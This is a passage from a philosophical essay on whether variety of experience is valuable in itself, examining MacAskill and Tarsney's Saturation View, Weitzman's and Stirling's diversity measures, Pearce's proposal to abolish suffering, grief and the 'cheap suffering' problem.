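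MacAskill faces the same difficulty in the Forethought essay. If his theory valued variety among whole lives, it would favour very unusual people over ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people were worse off and would gain more from help. This is a major reason he prefers to count experiences rather than lives. An unusual person shares most kinds of experience with everybody else, such as relief from a headache, so a theory that counts experiences would rarely give their interests much extra weight.

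### How much to give up for it

People who agree that variety is good in itself can still disagree about what it is worth. Baum and Owe imagine a box that makes anything inside it as diverse as possible, with no other effects. They are somewhat drawn to the idea of a happy medium, beyond which more diversity would just be a mess. But they suspect that this idea reflects aesthetic taste and the limits of human minds, and they tentatively conclude that more diversity is better.

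Baum and Owe then imagine a genie that can rearrange the cosmos in whatever way is morally best. It might produce the most wellbeing by repeating one small pattern of matter everywhere, which would reduce diversity. They disagree about what to ask the genie for. One of them would use diversity only as a tiebreaker, and so would never give up any wellbeing for it. The other would give up a little.

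Two people who both think diversity is good in itself may disagree about how much weight to give it, and that difference could decide what happens to most kinds of experience. Officials who used variety only as a tiebreaker would give up 999 kinds of experience for 0.1% more welfare, but they might keep them all if they gave variety even a small weight of its own. That would depend on how they measured variety and how much each additional kind was worth.

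## How variety can be measured and weighed

Officials who gave variety some weight would need a way to judge which of two worlds is more varied. Counting kinds of experience would not be enough. A world with nine sorts of visual pleasure and nothing else has more kinds than a world with music, humour and one sort of visual pleasure, but it seems less varied. They would also need a rule for weighing variety against welfare, because a variety score alone doesn't determine how much happiness to give up for it.

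### Number, balance and difference

In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) argues that researchers in fields from ecology to energy policy mean much the same three things by diversity, which he calls variety, balance and disparity. Variety, used more narrowly than usual, is the number of categories. Balance is how evenly things fall into them, and disparity is how much the categories differ.

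Suppose that of a population's million experiences, 999,998 are of music, one is of humour and one is of grief. This population has as many kinds of experience as one that divides its time equally among the three, but far less balance. The world of visual pleasures lacks disparity, because its kinds of experience are similar to one another. So does a community of twenty kinds of beetle, which in Stirling's example is less diverse than a community with fewer species that include insects, reptiles and mammals.

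Disparity also affects the count, because nobody can count kinds before deciding which differences separate one kind from another. "Renewable energy" may be one category or several, such as wind, solar and tidal. Seeing colours could likewise be one kind of experience or millions.

Stirling combines the three components in a formula. Take two kinds, multiply the distance between them by the share of all experiences that belongs to each, do the same for every pair, and add up the results:

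*D* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between kinds *i* and *j*, and *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are their shares. Suppose kinds *a* and *b* are 1 apart, and *c* is 10 from both. If each has a third of all experiences, *D* is (1 + 10 + 10)/9, or about 2.33. If *b* then disappears and the other two have half each, *D* rises to 10 × ½ × ½ = 2.5. It rises because *a* and *b* are very similar, and losing *b* increases *c*'s share from a third to a half. That may be reasonable when measuring the variety of an energy supply, but it is a problem for somebody worried about losing kinds of experience.

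People can weight the components differently by raising the distances and the shares to different powers, and Stirling does not offer *D* as the one correct measure. If they ignore the shares, the example scores 21 with all three kinds and 10 without *b*. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* describes the same three components and reports that researchers have no unified framework for measuring them.

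### What the loss of a crane would cost

Livermore favours a measure devised by the economist Martin Weitzman, which ignores shares and depends only on which kinds exist. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, defines the diversity of a set *S* by a rule that refers back to smaller sets:

*V*(*S*) = the largest value, over all members *i* of *S*, of *V*(*S* without *i*) + *d*(*i*, *S* without *i*)

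The last term is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour among the remaining members. A single kind scores 0. In the example above, *a* and *b* together score 1, and adding *c*, which is 10 from its nearest neighbour, brings the total to 11. The score falls to 10 if *a* disappears but to 1 if *c* does, so nearly all the variety in the set depends on *c*.

Livermore describes a simpler procedure, which starts with any member, keeps adding whichever one is nearest to those already chosen, and sums the distances. This also gives 11 here, but the two methods can disagree. If three kinds lie in a row, each 1 from the next, Livermore's procedure gives 2. Weitzman's rule gives 3, because the two ends are 2 apart and the middle one is 1 from either. The ends alone score 2 on both methods, so losing the middle kind lowers Weitzman's total but not Livermore's. People who agree about every distance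 could therefore still disagree about whether any variety had been lost.

Weitzman applied his rule to the fifteen species of crane, using differences in their DNA as distances. He put the whooping crane's chance of dying out in the wild within fifty years at 35%, but it has several close relatives, so its extinction would remove relatively little diversity. The black crowned crane and the grey crowned crane are genetically close to each other and very far from the other species. Their chances of extinction were 19% and 6%, which made the chance of losing both 1.14%. If conservationists could lower the grey crowned crane's risk to 5% by letting the black crowned crane's rise to 20%, the chance of losing both would fall to 1%, and they should expect to preserve more diversity.

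If two sorts of nostalgia resembled each other and nothing else, it might likewise be better to make one of them very safe than to divide the effort equally. But Weitzman says diversity is only part of what people want. Many who say they want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity really care about its beauty or majesty, and he would add such benefits separately.

Because Weitzman's measure leaves out balance, one occurrence of a kind counts as much as a billion. Officials could produce every known kind of experience once, for a few seconds each, get the maximum score for variety, and use the rest of their resources to make hedonium. The measure also leaves out how good an experience is, so a strange but barely pleasant tingle could count for more than falling in love.

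Baum and Owe do not favor perfect balance either. They point out that a collection with exactly one of everything has a rather uniform pattern, and they would instead fill a hundred places with 80 to 90 kinds, some occurring more often than others. They call this intuition tentative, and it may be partly a matter of taste.

### A landscape of kinds

MacAskill and Tarsney's Saturation View makes the value of each good experience depend on how much similar welfare already exists, rather than calculating variety separately and adding it to welfare. Forethought published a draft in April 2026, and MacAskill expects the finished paper to differ in several ways.

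The view starts with a space in which every point is a possible kind of experience and similar kinds lie close together. MacAskill compares it to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. Each good experience sends current to the lamp above its point and to the lamps nearby. Each extra unit of current brightens a lamp less than the one before, and no lamp can exceed a certain brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences, minus a total calculated separately for bad ones.

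In symbols:

*V*(*w*) = ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*)

*I*⁺(*s*) = Σ *f*(*u*ᵢ) *κ*(*d*(*t*ᵢ, *s*) / *R*(|*u*ᵢ|)), summed over all experiences with *u*ᵢ > 0

*I*⁻(*s*) is the same sum for experiences with *u*ᵢ < 0, with *f*(−*u*ᵢ) in place of *f*(*u*ᵢ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *w* | A world, which is a list of experiences |
| *t*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ | The kind and the welfare of experience *i*; *u*ᵢ is positive if the experience is good and negative if it is bad |
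| *s* | Any point in the space, that is, any possible kind |
| *d* | The distance between two kinds |
| *R* | Reach: how far an experience's influence extends, which may depend on the size of its welfare |
| *κ* | Falloff: 1 at the experience's own point, and 0 at the limit of its reach and beyond |
| *f* | Converts welfare into intensity; in the simplest version it leaves the number unchanged |
| *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ | The intensity of good and bad welfare at a point |
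| *φ* | The saturation function, which rises from 0 towards 1 by smaller and smaller steps |
| *C* | The cap: how much value is available at a point |
| *μ* | The measure: how large each region of the space is |
| ∫ … d*μ*(*s*) | Adds up the results over the whole space |

The Forethought essay illustrates this with a square of nine cells. Each experience divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally, and the saturation function is *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1). Suppose a world contains red experiences with a total welfare of 8, purple ones with 6 and turquoise ones with −4. Red is in the top left corner, so it gives 2 to each of four cells. Purple is next to it in the middle of the top edge, so it gives 1 to each of six cells, including those four. The intensities of good welfare are then:

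| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Centre | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An intensity of 3 gives a brightness of 3/4, and an intensity of 1 gives 1/2. Turquoise is in another corner and gives 1 unit of negative intensity to each of four cells. The value of the world is therefore 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 2.

If the officials produced only red experiences, the value would stay below 4 no matter how many they produced, because red reaches only four cells. If they produced only purple experiences, it would stay below 6. With enough experiences of every kind, it could get arbitrarily close to 9.

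### How fast copies should lose value

Under the same function, the world scores far higher if the officials divide resources among all 1,000 kinds of experience than if they put everything into one. Suppose the kinds are unrelated, so that none adds any intensity to another, and ignore the slight advantage of the best kind. If all 1,000 units of resources go to one kind, the world scores 1,000/1,001, or about 1. If each kind gets one unit, each scores a half, and the world scores 500.

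This is a very strong preference for variety. Suppose that every kind except the best yielded only a tenth of a unit of welfare. Dividing the resources equally would reduce total welfare from 1,000 to about 101 but raise the world's score from 1 to about 91. Many people who like variety would refuse to give up nine-tenths of all welfare for it. The function also makes the second copy of an experience with one unit of welfare worth only a third as much as the first. This doesn't fit MacAskill's claim that two copies of a blissful life are worth almost twice as much as one.

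He therefore prefers "soft" saturation, in which copies lose hardly any value until there are very many of them. A kind might need an enormous amount of welfare, say a trillion units, to reach half its maximum value, so the first thousand units would count almost equally. Or the curve could have a different shape, such as *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*ᵏ)^(1/*k*). If *k* is 10, *φ*(0.5) is about 0.49995, so the function is almost a straight line even halfway to its maximum.

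Soft saturation makes the view agree closely with the total view in ordinary cases. MacAskill compares this to physics, where Newton's laws are accurate enough for everyday purposes and fail only in unusual conditions. The agreement helps the view avoid some strange results, but it also means that the view starts to protect variety later. In the earlier case, the best kind yields 1.001 units of welfare and the others 1.000. If the curve keeps its original shape but a kind reaches half its maximum only at a trillion units, the officials should put about 500 million units of resources into the best kind before making anything else, so with only 1,000 units they should choose the monoculture.

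At one point MacAskill suggests that the halfway mark might be trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. If we take the low end of that range and assume one unit of welfare per copy, the officials would want about 5 × 10³² copies of the best experience before starting on a second kind. That is 25 billion trillion for each of the 20 billion galaxies that humanity might affect, and the officials might run out of matter before making that many. A curve gentle enough to give sensible answers about two happy people could therefore be too gentle to prevent the uniform future the view was meant to rule out. The draft does not say where the curve should lie between these extremes.

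### Why drab lives cannot add up

MacAskill's other main argument for the view is that it avoids Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. In the nine-cell example, the central cell holds experiences that are barely good or barely bad, and these add no intensity to any other cell. A world with huge numbers of excellent experiences in the eight outer cells scores almost 9, while a world of barely good experiences scores less than 1, however many it contains.

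This also blocks Parfit's step-by-step argument. Adding 10¹⁰⁰ barely good lives to the excellent world, while making everyone already there a little happier, is an improvement. The next step replaces this mixed population with one that has more total happiness, but in which everyone is equally and barely happy. On the Saturation View, that step is an improvement only if the kinds of experience stay the same. They cannot, because nobody can have the excellent kinds at a barely good level.

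The argument depends on the assumption that barely good experiences can occupy only a limited part of the space, which MacAskill calls "low-welfare confinement". Diminishing returns alone would not be enough. If barely good experiences could occupy all nine cells, enough of them would also score almost 9 and could overtake any particular excellent world.

MacAskill defends the assumption in two ways. First, he argues that some kinds of experience, such as a creative insight or an orgasm, cannot be only just worth having, whereas a bicycle ride can. This is plausible for those examples but less so for friendship or humour, which seem to come in every strength. Second, he argues that the space exists to represent considered moral judgements, so if people judge that no number of drab lives could equal a magnificent civilisation, the space should reflect that. This is a legitimate way to build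 a theory, but it means the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion partly by assumption. Somebody who found the conclusion acceptable could draw the space differently.

Livermore makes the more modest suggestion that when people picture a vast population with lives barely worth living, they may also picture everyone as alike. A philosopher Livermore quotes calls such a world "swarming". Livermore asks readers to imagine instead that the larger population's lives are as varied as those of 100,000 very happy people, but with more setbacks and fewer happy moments. Preferring the larger population then seems less obviously repugnant. If Livermore is right, people were partly reacting to sameness, and a theory of variety need not rule out every version of the conclusion that the larger population is better.

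The Saturation View may not rule out every version of Parfit's conclusion. His conclusion applies to *any* population of ten billion excellent lives, but the view guarantees only that *some* excellent world is better than every drab one. MacAskill thinks each experience should reach only a tiny part of the space. Suppose it reaches at most one part in a trillion trillion, and value is available equally everywhere. Ten billion people with a billion experiences each would then reach at most a hundred-thousandth of the space. If barely good experiences could reach 1% of it, enough of them could be worth up to a thousand times as much as those people's experiences. The view would avoid Parfit's conclusion for an immense and varied civilisation, but perhaps not for the ten billion people he described.

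The cap on value also limits which gambles are worth taking. On the total view, it can be worth giving up a guaranteed utopia for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently larger one. In the nine-cell example, every world is worth less than 9, so a guaranteed world worth 8 is better than any gamble that offers less than an 8/9 chance of something better and otherwise nothing. A drawback of the cap is that when a world is almost saturated, even an enormous benefit to its inhabitants adds almost nothing to its value.

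### Who sets the distances

In the Saturation View, experiences that differ only in background colour are a tiny distance apart, so blissful moments with different wallpaper lose value almost as exact copies do. But this works only if the distances are right. If the distances between details simply add up, two moments that differ in thirty trivial details might end up as far apart as an experience of music and one of grief.

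In Forethought's replies to critics, MacAskill says that a type is whatever is "meaningfully morally distinguishable", so a difference in wallpaper doesn't make a new type because it doesn't matter morally. The draft likewise treats distances as part of the moral theory and leaves open whether some independent notion of similarity lies behind them. The theory therefore doesn't determine which differences matter. People have to decide that before they can use it to work out the consequences.

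Weitzman's answer to critics of his distances was that they should propose better ones, because anyone who cannot say how different two things are has almost no hope of saying how diverse a large collection is. The challenge is fair, but he could at least start from laboratory measurements of DNA, and nobody has an equivalent for measuring how different humour is from the smell of rain.

Livermore thinks some rough comparisons are uncontroversial, such as that two horses have more similar experiences than a horse and a cat, which in turn have more similar experiences than a horse and an octopus. For a more exact measure, Livermore suggests treating each experience as a probability distribution over possible features and using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In its basic form, however, this becomes infinite whenever one distribution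 gives zero probability to a feature that the other allows. Any experience with some music in it would be infinitely far from every experience without music. People worried about simplification care about such cases, so the measure would need adjusting to handle them.

Besides distances, the formula needs a measure *μ*, which sets how much room each region takes up, and a cap *C*, which sets how much value is available there. The formula allows room to be assigned in different ways. If room depends on how many differences people can detect, vision might take up a thousand times as much of the space as humour, and officials would have reason to produce a huge range of sights before a second kind of joke. If all the broad kinds of experience get equal room, the priorities would be quite different.

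Rough judgements are probably good enough for comparing the contented workers with people today, because losing music, smell and humour is a large loss on almost any sensible set of distances. Rough judgements are much less reliable as instructions for filling galaxies. Baum and Owe observe that the definition of diversity can matter a great deal when there is a lot of diversity. A device for maximising the variety of languages could give everybody a second language unrelated to any other, or create one enormous family of related languages, and each result would be the most diverse on some definition. Officials who optimised for a slightly mistaken set of distances could end up with a vast range of experiences that differ in ways nobody cares about.

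### Ancient Egyptians and distant galaxies

If additional copies add less value, the value of creating a life depends on who else has existed. Suppose *x* units of one kind of welfare have a value of *x*/(*x* + 1), and people can create either 10 units of one kind or 8 units of an unrelated kind. In an empty universe, the first option adds 0.909 and the second adds 0.889, so the first is better. If a distant galaxy already contains 100 units of the first kind, the first option adds only about 0.0009 and the second is much better, even though nothing has changed for anyone the choice affects.

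Philosophers call a theory "separable" if its ranking of two options never depends on lives that the choice doesn't affect. The total view is separable. Many people find non-separable theories strange, because it seems that nobody should have to study ancient Egypt, or wait for news of aliens, before deciding whether to create a happy person.

MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety has already given up separability, since whether a world is varied depends on how its lives compare. This is correct, but people who are more confident in separability than in the value of variety may take it as a reason to stop valuing variety. He also argues that the problem would rarely arise in practice. If each experience affects only a tiny region, two small populations will usually occupy different regions, and the value of both together is the sum of their values. With soft saturation, even populations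 that overlap barely affect each other's value until they become enormous.

In the remaining case, overlap is very large. The Forethought essay imagines that perfect replicas of an Egyptian society have already existed trillions of times. MacAskill finds it natural to think that this matters, and that creating some new form of life would now be better than creating another replica. Many people would agree, but it is harder to accept that a person's joy could add less value because strangers in another galaxy have similar experiences, when it feels just as good to that person. On MacAskill's view, the joy is just as good for the person but adds less to the value of the whole world.

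### If every kind already exists

The total view has a problem if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely, because adding one more happy life to an infinite sum does not change it. The Saturation View does better in some infinite worlds. It gives a finite score to a world with infinitely many copies of one happy life, and adding a few happy lives of very different kinds raises that score.

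A reader of Forethought's replies points out that this doesn't help if the infinite universe is also varied enough. Every kind of experience would then occur infinitely often and every region would already contribute all the value it could, so nothing anyone did could make the world better.

The draft discusses two responses. One is to accept that such a world is already perfect. The other, which MacAskill leans towards, is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. An extra happy experience would then improve a saturated world, but only by an infinitesimal amount.

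This keeps the judgement that more happiness is better, but it seems to lose the preference for variety. Suppose that an infinite amount *N* of some kind already exists. With the function *x*/(*x* + 1), adding *r* more units raises the value by about *r*/*N*². For any finite *r*, the gain is practically proportional to *r*, so the officials' own copies never become noticeably less valuable. If the universe already contained an infinite amount of every kind, they would do best to put everything they have into the single kind that gave the largest infinitesimal gain per unit of resources.

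Uncertainty about the universe makes this less worrying. If there is even a small chance that most kinds of experience are still rare, an ordinary gain in that case outweighs any infinitesimal gain if they are already common. Officials who maximised expected value would therefore plan as if most kinds were still rare. But the case for variety would then depend on the chance that others had not already made them common.

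### Experiences or lives

The formula works equally well if the points in the space stand for whole lives instead of single experiences. Livermore shows the difference with three people, Abe, Betty and Caleb, and three kinds of experience, X, Y and Z. In the first world, each person has X, then Y, then Z. In the second, Abe has X, Y and Z, Betty has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z. Each kind of experience occurs three times in each world, so the two worlds have equally varied experiences, but the first has no variety of lives because all three are the same.

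How much variety there is depends on whether we count experiences or lives. If people lived for millions of years and all went through everything human beings have ever felt, in the same order, they would lose none of the present variety of experiences, but there would be no variety among their lives.

Livermore leans towards measuring variety across lives rather than experiences, because a person's experiences run into one another and it may be impossible to isolate a single one. MacAskill leans towards experiences, mainly because counting lives would favour unusual people. Suppose a million people live almost identical lives with one unit of welfare each, and a hermit with one unit lives like nobody else. If the value of each kind of life is *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is its total welfare, an extra unit adds about 0.17 if it goes to the hermit and about a trillionth if it goes to one of the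 million. Soft saturation would nearly remove this bias. If a kind of life reached half its maximum value only at a trillion units, the two gains would differ by about two parts in a million. But the bias would return in a population large enough for variety to matter.

A reader, Vitalik, raised a related worry that the view would favor giving spare resources to one wealthy tycoon instead of to a billion people with moderately good lives, because the world had no tycoons yet. MacAskill accepts that this can happen. But he adds that welfare is not part of what defines a kind of life, so making somebody richer or happier adds variety only if their life also becomes different in some meaningful way. If variety stays the same, inequality never makes a world better.

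Counting experiences requires deciding what counts as a single experience. Forethought's essay suggests that the units might be very small, so that having an insight during a headache would count as two experiences. This conflicts with Shepherd's account, on which the value of the day's first coffee belongs to the whole experience. A world could contain the pleasure, the smell and the anticipation separately without anyone ever enjoying a cup of coffee. But if combinations count as separate kinds, there will be vastly more kinds, and many will differ only trivially.

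Small units also change which lives can rank highly under the theory. A life that mixes wonderful moments with almost as much agony may be barely worth living overall, but its best moments are still excellent and can fall in parts of the space that muzak and potatoes cannot reach. MacAskill accepts that enough of these "rollercoaster" lives could be better than a population of excellent ones. He doesn't find this repugnant, and he is commissioning research on whether other people do.

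## Whether painful experiences are part of the variety worth keeping

Lives with extreme highs and lows would be better without the agony if everything else in them stayed the same. Grief, fear and melancholy are harder to judge. Many people would gladly never have toothache again but would refuse a treatment that made them unable to mourn. If everyone accepted such a treatment, whole kinds of experience would disappear.

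Someone who thinks this would be a loss might be making any of three claims:

- *Painful experiences are valuable in themselves.* Some melancholy would then make a world better even if it did nothing for anyone.
- *They are needed for other valuable experiences.* Perhaps a person who has never been lonely cannot fully enjoy company.
- *They are parts of mixed experiences that are good as wholes.* Remembering a dead friend can be sad and sweet at once, and without the sadness it would be a different experience.

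A person who believes only that pain is needed for other things should accept any substitute that does the same job without hurting.

### A scale that starts at seventy

Pearce thinks engineers could provide such a substitute. HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007) sets out his plan to end suffering throughout the living world, including psychological pains such as loneliness and grief. He considers electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, but thinks people in constant, uniform bliss would stop responding to their surroundings and not want to raise children. He thinks drugs might help, but he prefers to change genes. A few people, whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic, are nearly always extremely happy, yet energetic and able to react appropriately to events. Pearce would like everyone to be born this way, and later generations to be happier still.

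People now rely on pain to warn them of danger and to know when something has gone wrong. Pearce argues that an intelligent creature needs sensitivity to differences in feeling, wherever on the scale they fall. In the interview *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce and Raal (2025) discuss a scale on which people's feelings now run from −10 to +10, and Pearce suggests a future range of +70 to +100. Someone who touched a hot stove might drop from 95 to 71 and pull their hand away, while still feeling far better than anyone does today. The future range is wider than the present one, so it would leave plenty of room for contrast.

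The psychologist Brock Bastian doubts that this would work. In his debate with Pearce, *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?* (Pearce and Bastian, 2020), he argues that a fall in pleasure makes people less keen to pursue a reward, whereas a sudden pain makes them avoid a threat. He also thinks happiness is largely relative. People adapt to what they have, so a life of pleasure becomes less pleasurable without something worse to compare it with, and low levels of bliss might come to feel quite uncomfortable. Pearce answers that people who have been depressed all their lives suffer horribly without any happiness of their own to compare it with.

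His answer shows that feeling bad doesn't require a memory of feeling good, and the reverse is probably true too. The point about alarms is harder to dismiss. Hyperthymic people are evidence that a high mood is compatible with good judgement, but presumably most of them still feel pain when they burn themselves. In HedWeb's *Objections*, Pearce allows that unpleasant feelings might turn out to be indispensable for some kinds of judgement or self-examination, in which case he expects his project to appeal to fewer people.

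Even if the substitute worked perfectly, it would not preserve the kinds of experience it replaced. Pearce says people could keep the functions of anxiety, guilt and even depression "without their nasty raw feels". But a dip from 95 to 75 would not feel like melancholy, even if it made someone just as thoughtful. His proposal therefore answers people who think pain is useful, but not those who think painful experiences are valuable in themselves.

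Pearce asks us to suppose that humans met an alien civilisation whose members had for generations felt only differing degrees of bliss. He doubts that more than a tiny fraction of people would urge the aliens to bring back their ancestors' suffering, and he infers that attachment to suffering is mostly status quo bias. The argument is persuasive about agony and despair, but less so about melancholy. A visitor might reasonably tell the aliens about a quiet, sad way of listening to music that they had never known and might like to try. But the visitor would recommend it because the aliens might enjoy or at least value it, not because it was painful.

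Variety alone gives little reason to keep any particular painful experience. If Pearce is right that future wellbeing could be as diverse as people choose, they might lose ten kinds of painful experience and gain a hundred kinds of blissful ones.

### Grief for someone loved

Suppose a woman with Pearce's upgraded biology loses her husband of fifty years. Her wellbeing falls from 95 to 72. She notices his absence everywhere, tells stories about him and changes her plans for the rest of her life, but she never feels bad. Some people will envy her, and others will suspect that she did not really love him.

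Cholbi (2017), in *Finding the Good in Grief*, discusses Meursault, the character in Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger* who does not grieve for his mother at all. He declines to see her body, smokes and drinks coffee, and sheds no tears. Cholbi quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks it is better to be pained by the death of someone you love than to be indifferent to it. Kagan seems right, but Meursault is indifferent because he is hardly attached to anyone. The widow was deeply attached to her husband, and his death matters more to her than anything else that has happened. If people pity Meursault because he lacks love, that reason does not apply to her.

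Cholbi argues that pain is part of what makes grief good. If it were only a drawback that mourners accept for some benefit, the best grief would be painless, and of two siblings with similar relationships to their dead father, the one who hurt less would be better off. Cholbi finds this far from obvious. Some mourners seek the pain out, as Augustine did when he kept looking for a dead friend in the places they had shared. Cholbi compares this with his own years as a runner, when he came to find painless runs unsatisfying, though the pain still felt bad. He adds that taking Juliet's suicide out of Shakespeare's play would make it a different play without improving it.

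This claim about mixed experiences needs an account of what is good about the whole experience. Cholbi's answer is that grief can lead to self-knowledge. When a person who was central to your life dies, you have to ask who you are without them. The anger, fear and even joy you feel while grieving are evidence of what you care about. But not all grief leads to self-knowledge, and Cholbi says that when it doesn't, the pain is "uncompensated". He also sees little reason to think that grief is valuable in itself.

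Cholbi's argument therefore supports grief less than its defenders might want. The widow can still ask who she is without her husband even if she doesn't suffer, and if dips in her wellbeing reveal what she cares about, she may learn as much as she would have by suffering. Her mourning would be a different activity, as Cholbi says of the play without the suicide, but it could be just as good.

People also disagree about whether ordinary grief is good for those who feel it. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) describes a long tradition of arguing that it isn't, including a letter by the Stoic Seneca and a Buddhist ideal of "not-grief". Grief is often shorter than people expect. In *Love and Death*, Moller (2007) quotes a leading researcher's summary that many bereaved people, sometimes the majority, return to normal functioning fairly quickly. Moller thinks this is regrettable in one respect.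 In *Grief and Recovery*, Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder (2017) respond to his argument and to the claim that a person who recovers within two or three months and soon remarries has failed their dead spouse. If people can recover quickly from losing someone they loved deeply, the amount of pain is a poor measure of love, though love might still require some pain.

Bittersweet memory may be a better example of a mixed experience than the first weeks of grief. McCombs School of Business' *Happiness and Grief Are a Paradox Worth Embracing* observes that a memory that once brought tears may later bring a warm smile, and that the ache and the joy can be present together. On Shepherd's account, the value of such a moment would belong to the combination, so removing the ache might lose some of the good. Pearce could allow some of these moments. He wants to abolish experience below "hedonic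 zero", the point where feelings change from good to bad, and a memory that is slightly sad but pleasant overall is above it. But he could not allow the despair that came before. It is unclear whether a mind that had never felt anything below zero could have the same bittersweet memory, or only a pleasant one with a slight dip in pleasure.

### Predators and prey

Wild animals raise a similar question on a much larger scale. Livermore imagines a Managed Nature Program, in which people keep animal numbers down with contraceptives, feed predators a protein-rich vegetarian diet and give them toys that behave like prey. Suppose humane farming rules prevent one unit of suffering per $1,000 spent, and the programme prevents the same amount for less. Anyone who supports the farming rules because they reduce suffering would then seem to have at least as much reason to support the programme.

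Livermore suggests that variety could be a reason to resist the programme, because wild animals have far more varied experiences than domesticated ones and it might half-domesticate them. The value is in experiences such as hunting, foraging and raising young, which might become duller and more uniform under human management. Livermore doesn't claim that being eaten adds valuable variety.

The obvious objection is that animals suffer to provide this variety. A hare gains nothing from the world's wide range of experience, and it may die in terror to help maintain that range. In *Copied Colonies*, by contrast, the society gives up additional happy lives for variety, and nobody has to suffer. In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, Pearce describes what traditional conservationists want to preserve as "sentient beings hurting, harming and killing each other".

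Variety also seems too weak a reason to leave all of nature alone. Livermore's preferred measure ignores how common each kind of experience is, so a few small reserves would preserve almost as much variety as keeping predators across the whole planet. And if people can create new kinds of experience, as Livermore hopes, they could replace the lost variety with animals that flourish without hunting each other. Livermore offers variety as one consideration among several, and it may be enough to decide between two programmes that reduce suffering about equally.

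### Two hells

The animals suffer as a side effect of variety. MacAskill also asks whether variety in the suffering itself makes things worse, and compares two worlds. In Diverse Hell, Satan creates an enormous number of people, each tortured in a different way, and some suffer slightly more than others. Uniform Hell has as many people, but all are perfect copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell, so it contains more suffering in total.

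MacAskill is inclined to think Diverse Hell is worse, though he finds this less clear than the case of good lives. He looks for support in traditional pictures of hell, such as Dante's, which usually contain many different torments. But he notes that the torments may vary only because the punishments have to fit different sins, and that Sisyphus's punishment is frightening partly because it never changes. In Forethought's replies to comments, he describes his intuitions as mixed.

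The Forethought essay considers three ways for the Saturation View to treat suffering:

1. Variety matters only for good experiences, and suffering adds up as it does on the total view.
2. Similar suffering counts for less as it accumulates, just as similar happiness does, and the worst possible world is as bad as the best is good.
3. Similar suffering counts for less as it accumulates, but the worst possible world is further from zero than the best.

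MacAskill uses the second by default. If suffering has a lower limit, he finds it natural to think this limit should be further from zero. But some large and varied population of suffering people would then be so bad that no number of happy people could make up for it, and he isn't sure whether that is a problem.

### Cheap suffering

Any limit on the badness of suffering has a disturbing result. Take the simple curve from the nine-cell example, *x*/(*x* + 1), and suppose that a world already contains a billion units of one kind of torture. The badness of that torture is within a billionth of its limit, so another trillion units would make the world worse by less than a billionth. A single, barely pleasant bicycle ride, worth 0.001 units of welfare and unlike anything else in the world, would make it better by about 0.001. Under the theory, adding both the extra torture and the ride is therefore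 better than adding neither.

MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. It resembles the problem Timmerman and Pereira found for Bramble within a single life, but here each additional victim may be a different person who has never suffered before. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that it has difficulty with very bad worlds.

He could avoid it by letting suffering add up without limit, but this has a drawback too. In the nine-cell example, the value of happiness always stays below 9, so 9,000 slightly unpleasant moments, each worth −0.001, would outweigh the best possible world. So would a one-in-a-trillion chance of ten million billion such moments. A softer curve and a larger space would make the numbers bigger but wouldn't solve the problem. In MacAskill's own example, a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering would be better than a billion billion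 galaxies of bliss that came with an unimaginably small chance of enough lives just short of worth living. On the total view, one could always add enough bliss to compensate, but here the value of bliss has a limit.

MacAskill argues that cheap suffering is not unique to his theory. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. You can press a button that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. On any theory that limits how bad things can get, those trillion lives make the universe almost no worse if it already contains enough suffering. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore press the button. He concludes that one has to accept cheap suffering, let tiny chances of vast suffering dominate every decision, or stop maximising expected value.

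This shows that many theories share the problem, but it doesn't make the problem easier to accept. MacAskill would soften it by setting the limit so high that additional suffering counts for little only when there are astronomical numbers of near-copies, where he thinks intuitions may be unreliable. But digital minds are easy to copy, and his theory was meant to handle numbers that large. People who give priority to suffering may prefer a theory in which it adds up without limit. Pearce writes in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017) that preventing pain should always come before creating pleasure, and he tells Raal that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering.

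### Variety among good experiences only

Anyone focused on suffering has a more basic reason to doubt the value of variety. There are presumably as many ways to feel bad as to feel good, so if variety matters in itself, officials have a reason to produce both kinds of feeling. Livermore warns that if every unusual experience counted, a world in which someone suffers in a very distinctive way might be better than one in which the same person has a good but common life.

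Livermore therefore counts only differences among good experiences and treats suffering as equally bad whether it is rare or common. One might object that this asymmetry is arbitrary, as Timmerman and Pereira objected to treating repeated pleasures and repeated pains differently. Livermore replies that wellbeing and suffering are very different things, so it isn't obvious why treating them differently needs a justification when treating them alike doesn't. This seems a good reply, since people want as much wellbeing and as little suffering as possible, and so might well care about variety only in wellbeing.

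MacAskill mentions a similar version of his view, with many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience. Diversity would then not make Diverse Hell worse than Uniform Hell. But if the badness of suffering still had a limit, this version would not solve the cheap suffering problem. It could even extend it, because a new form of torture would also add little badness once enough suffering of other kinds had accumulated.

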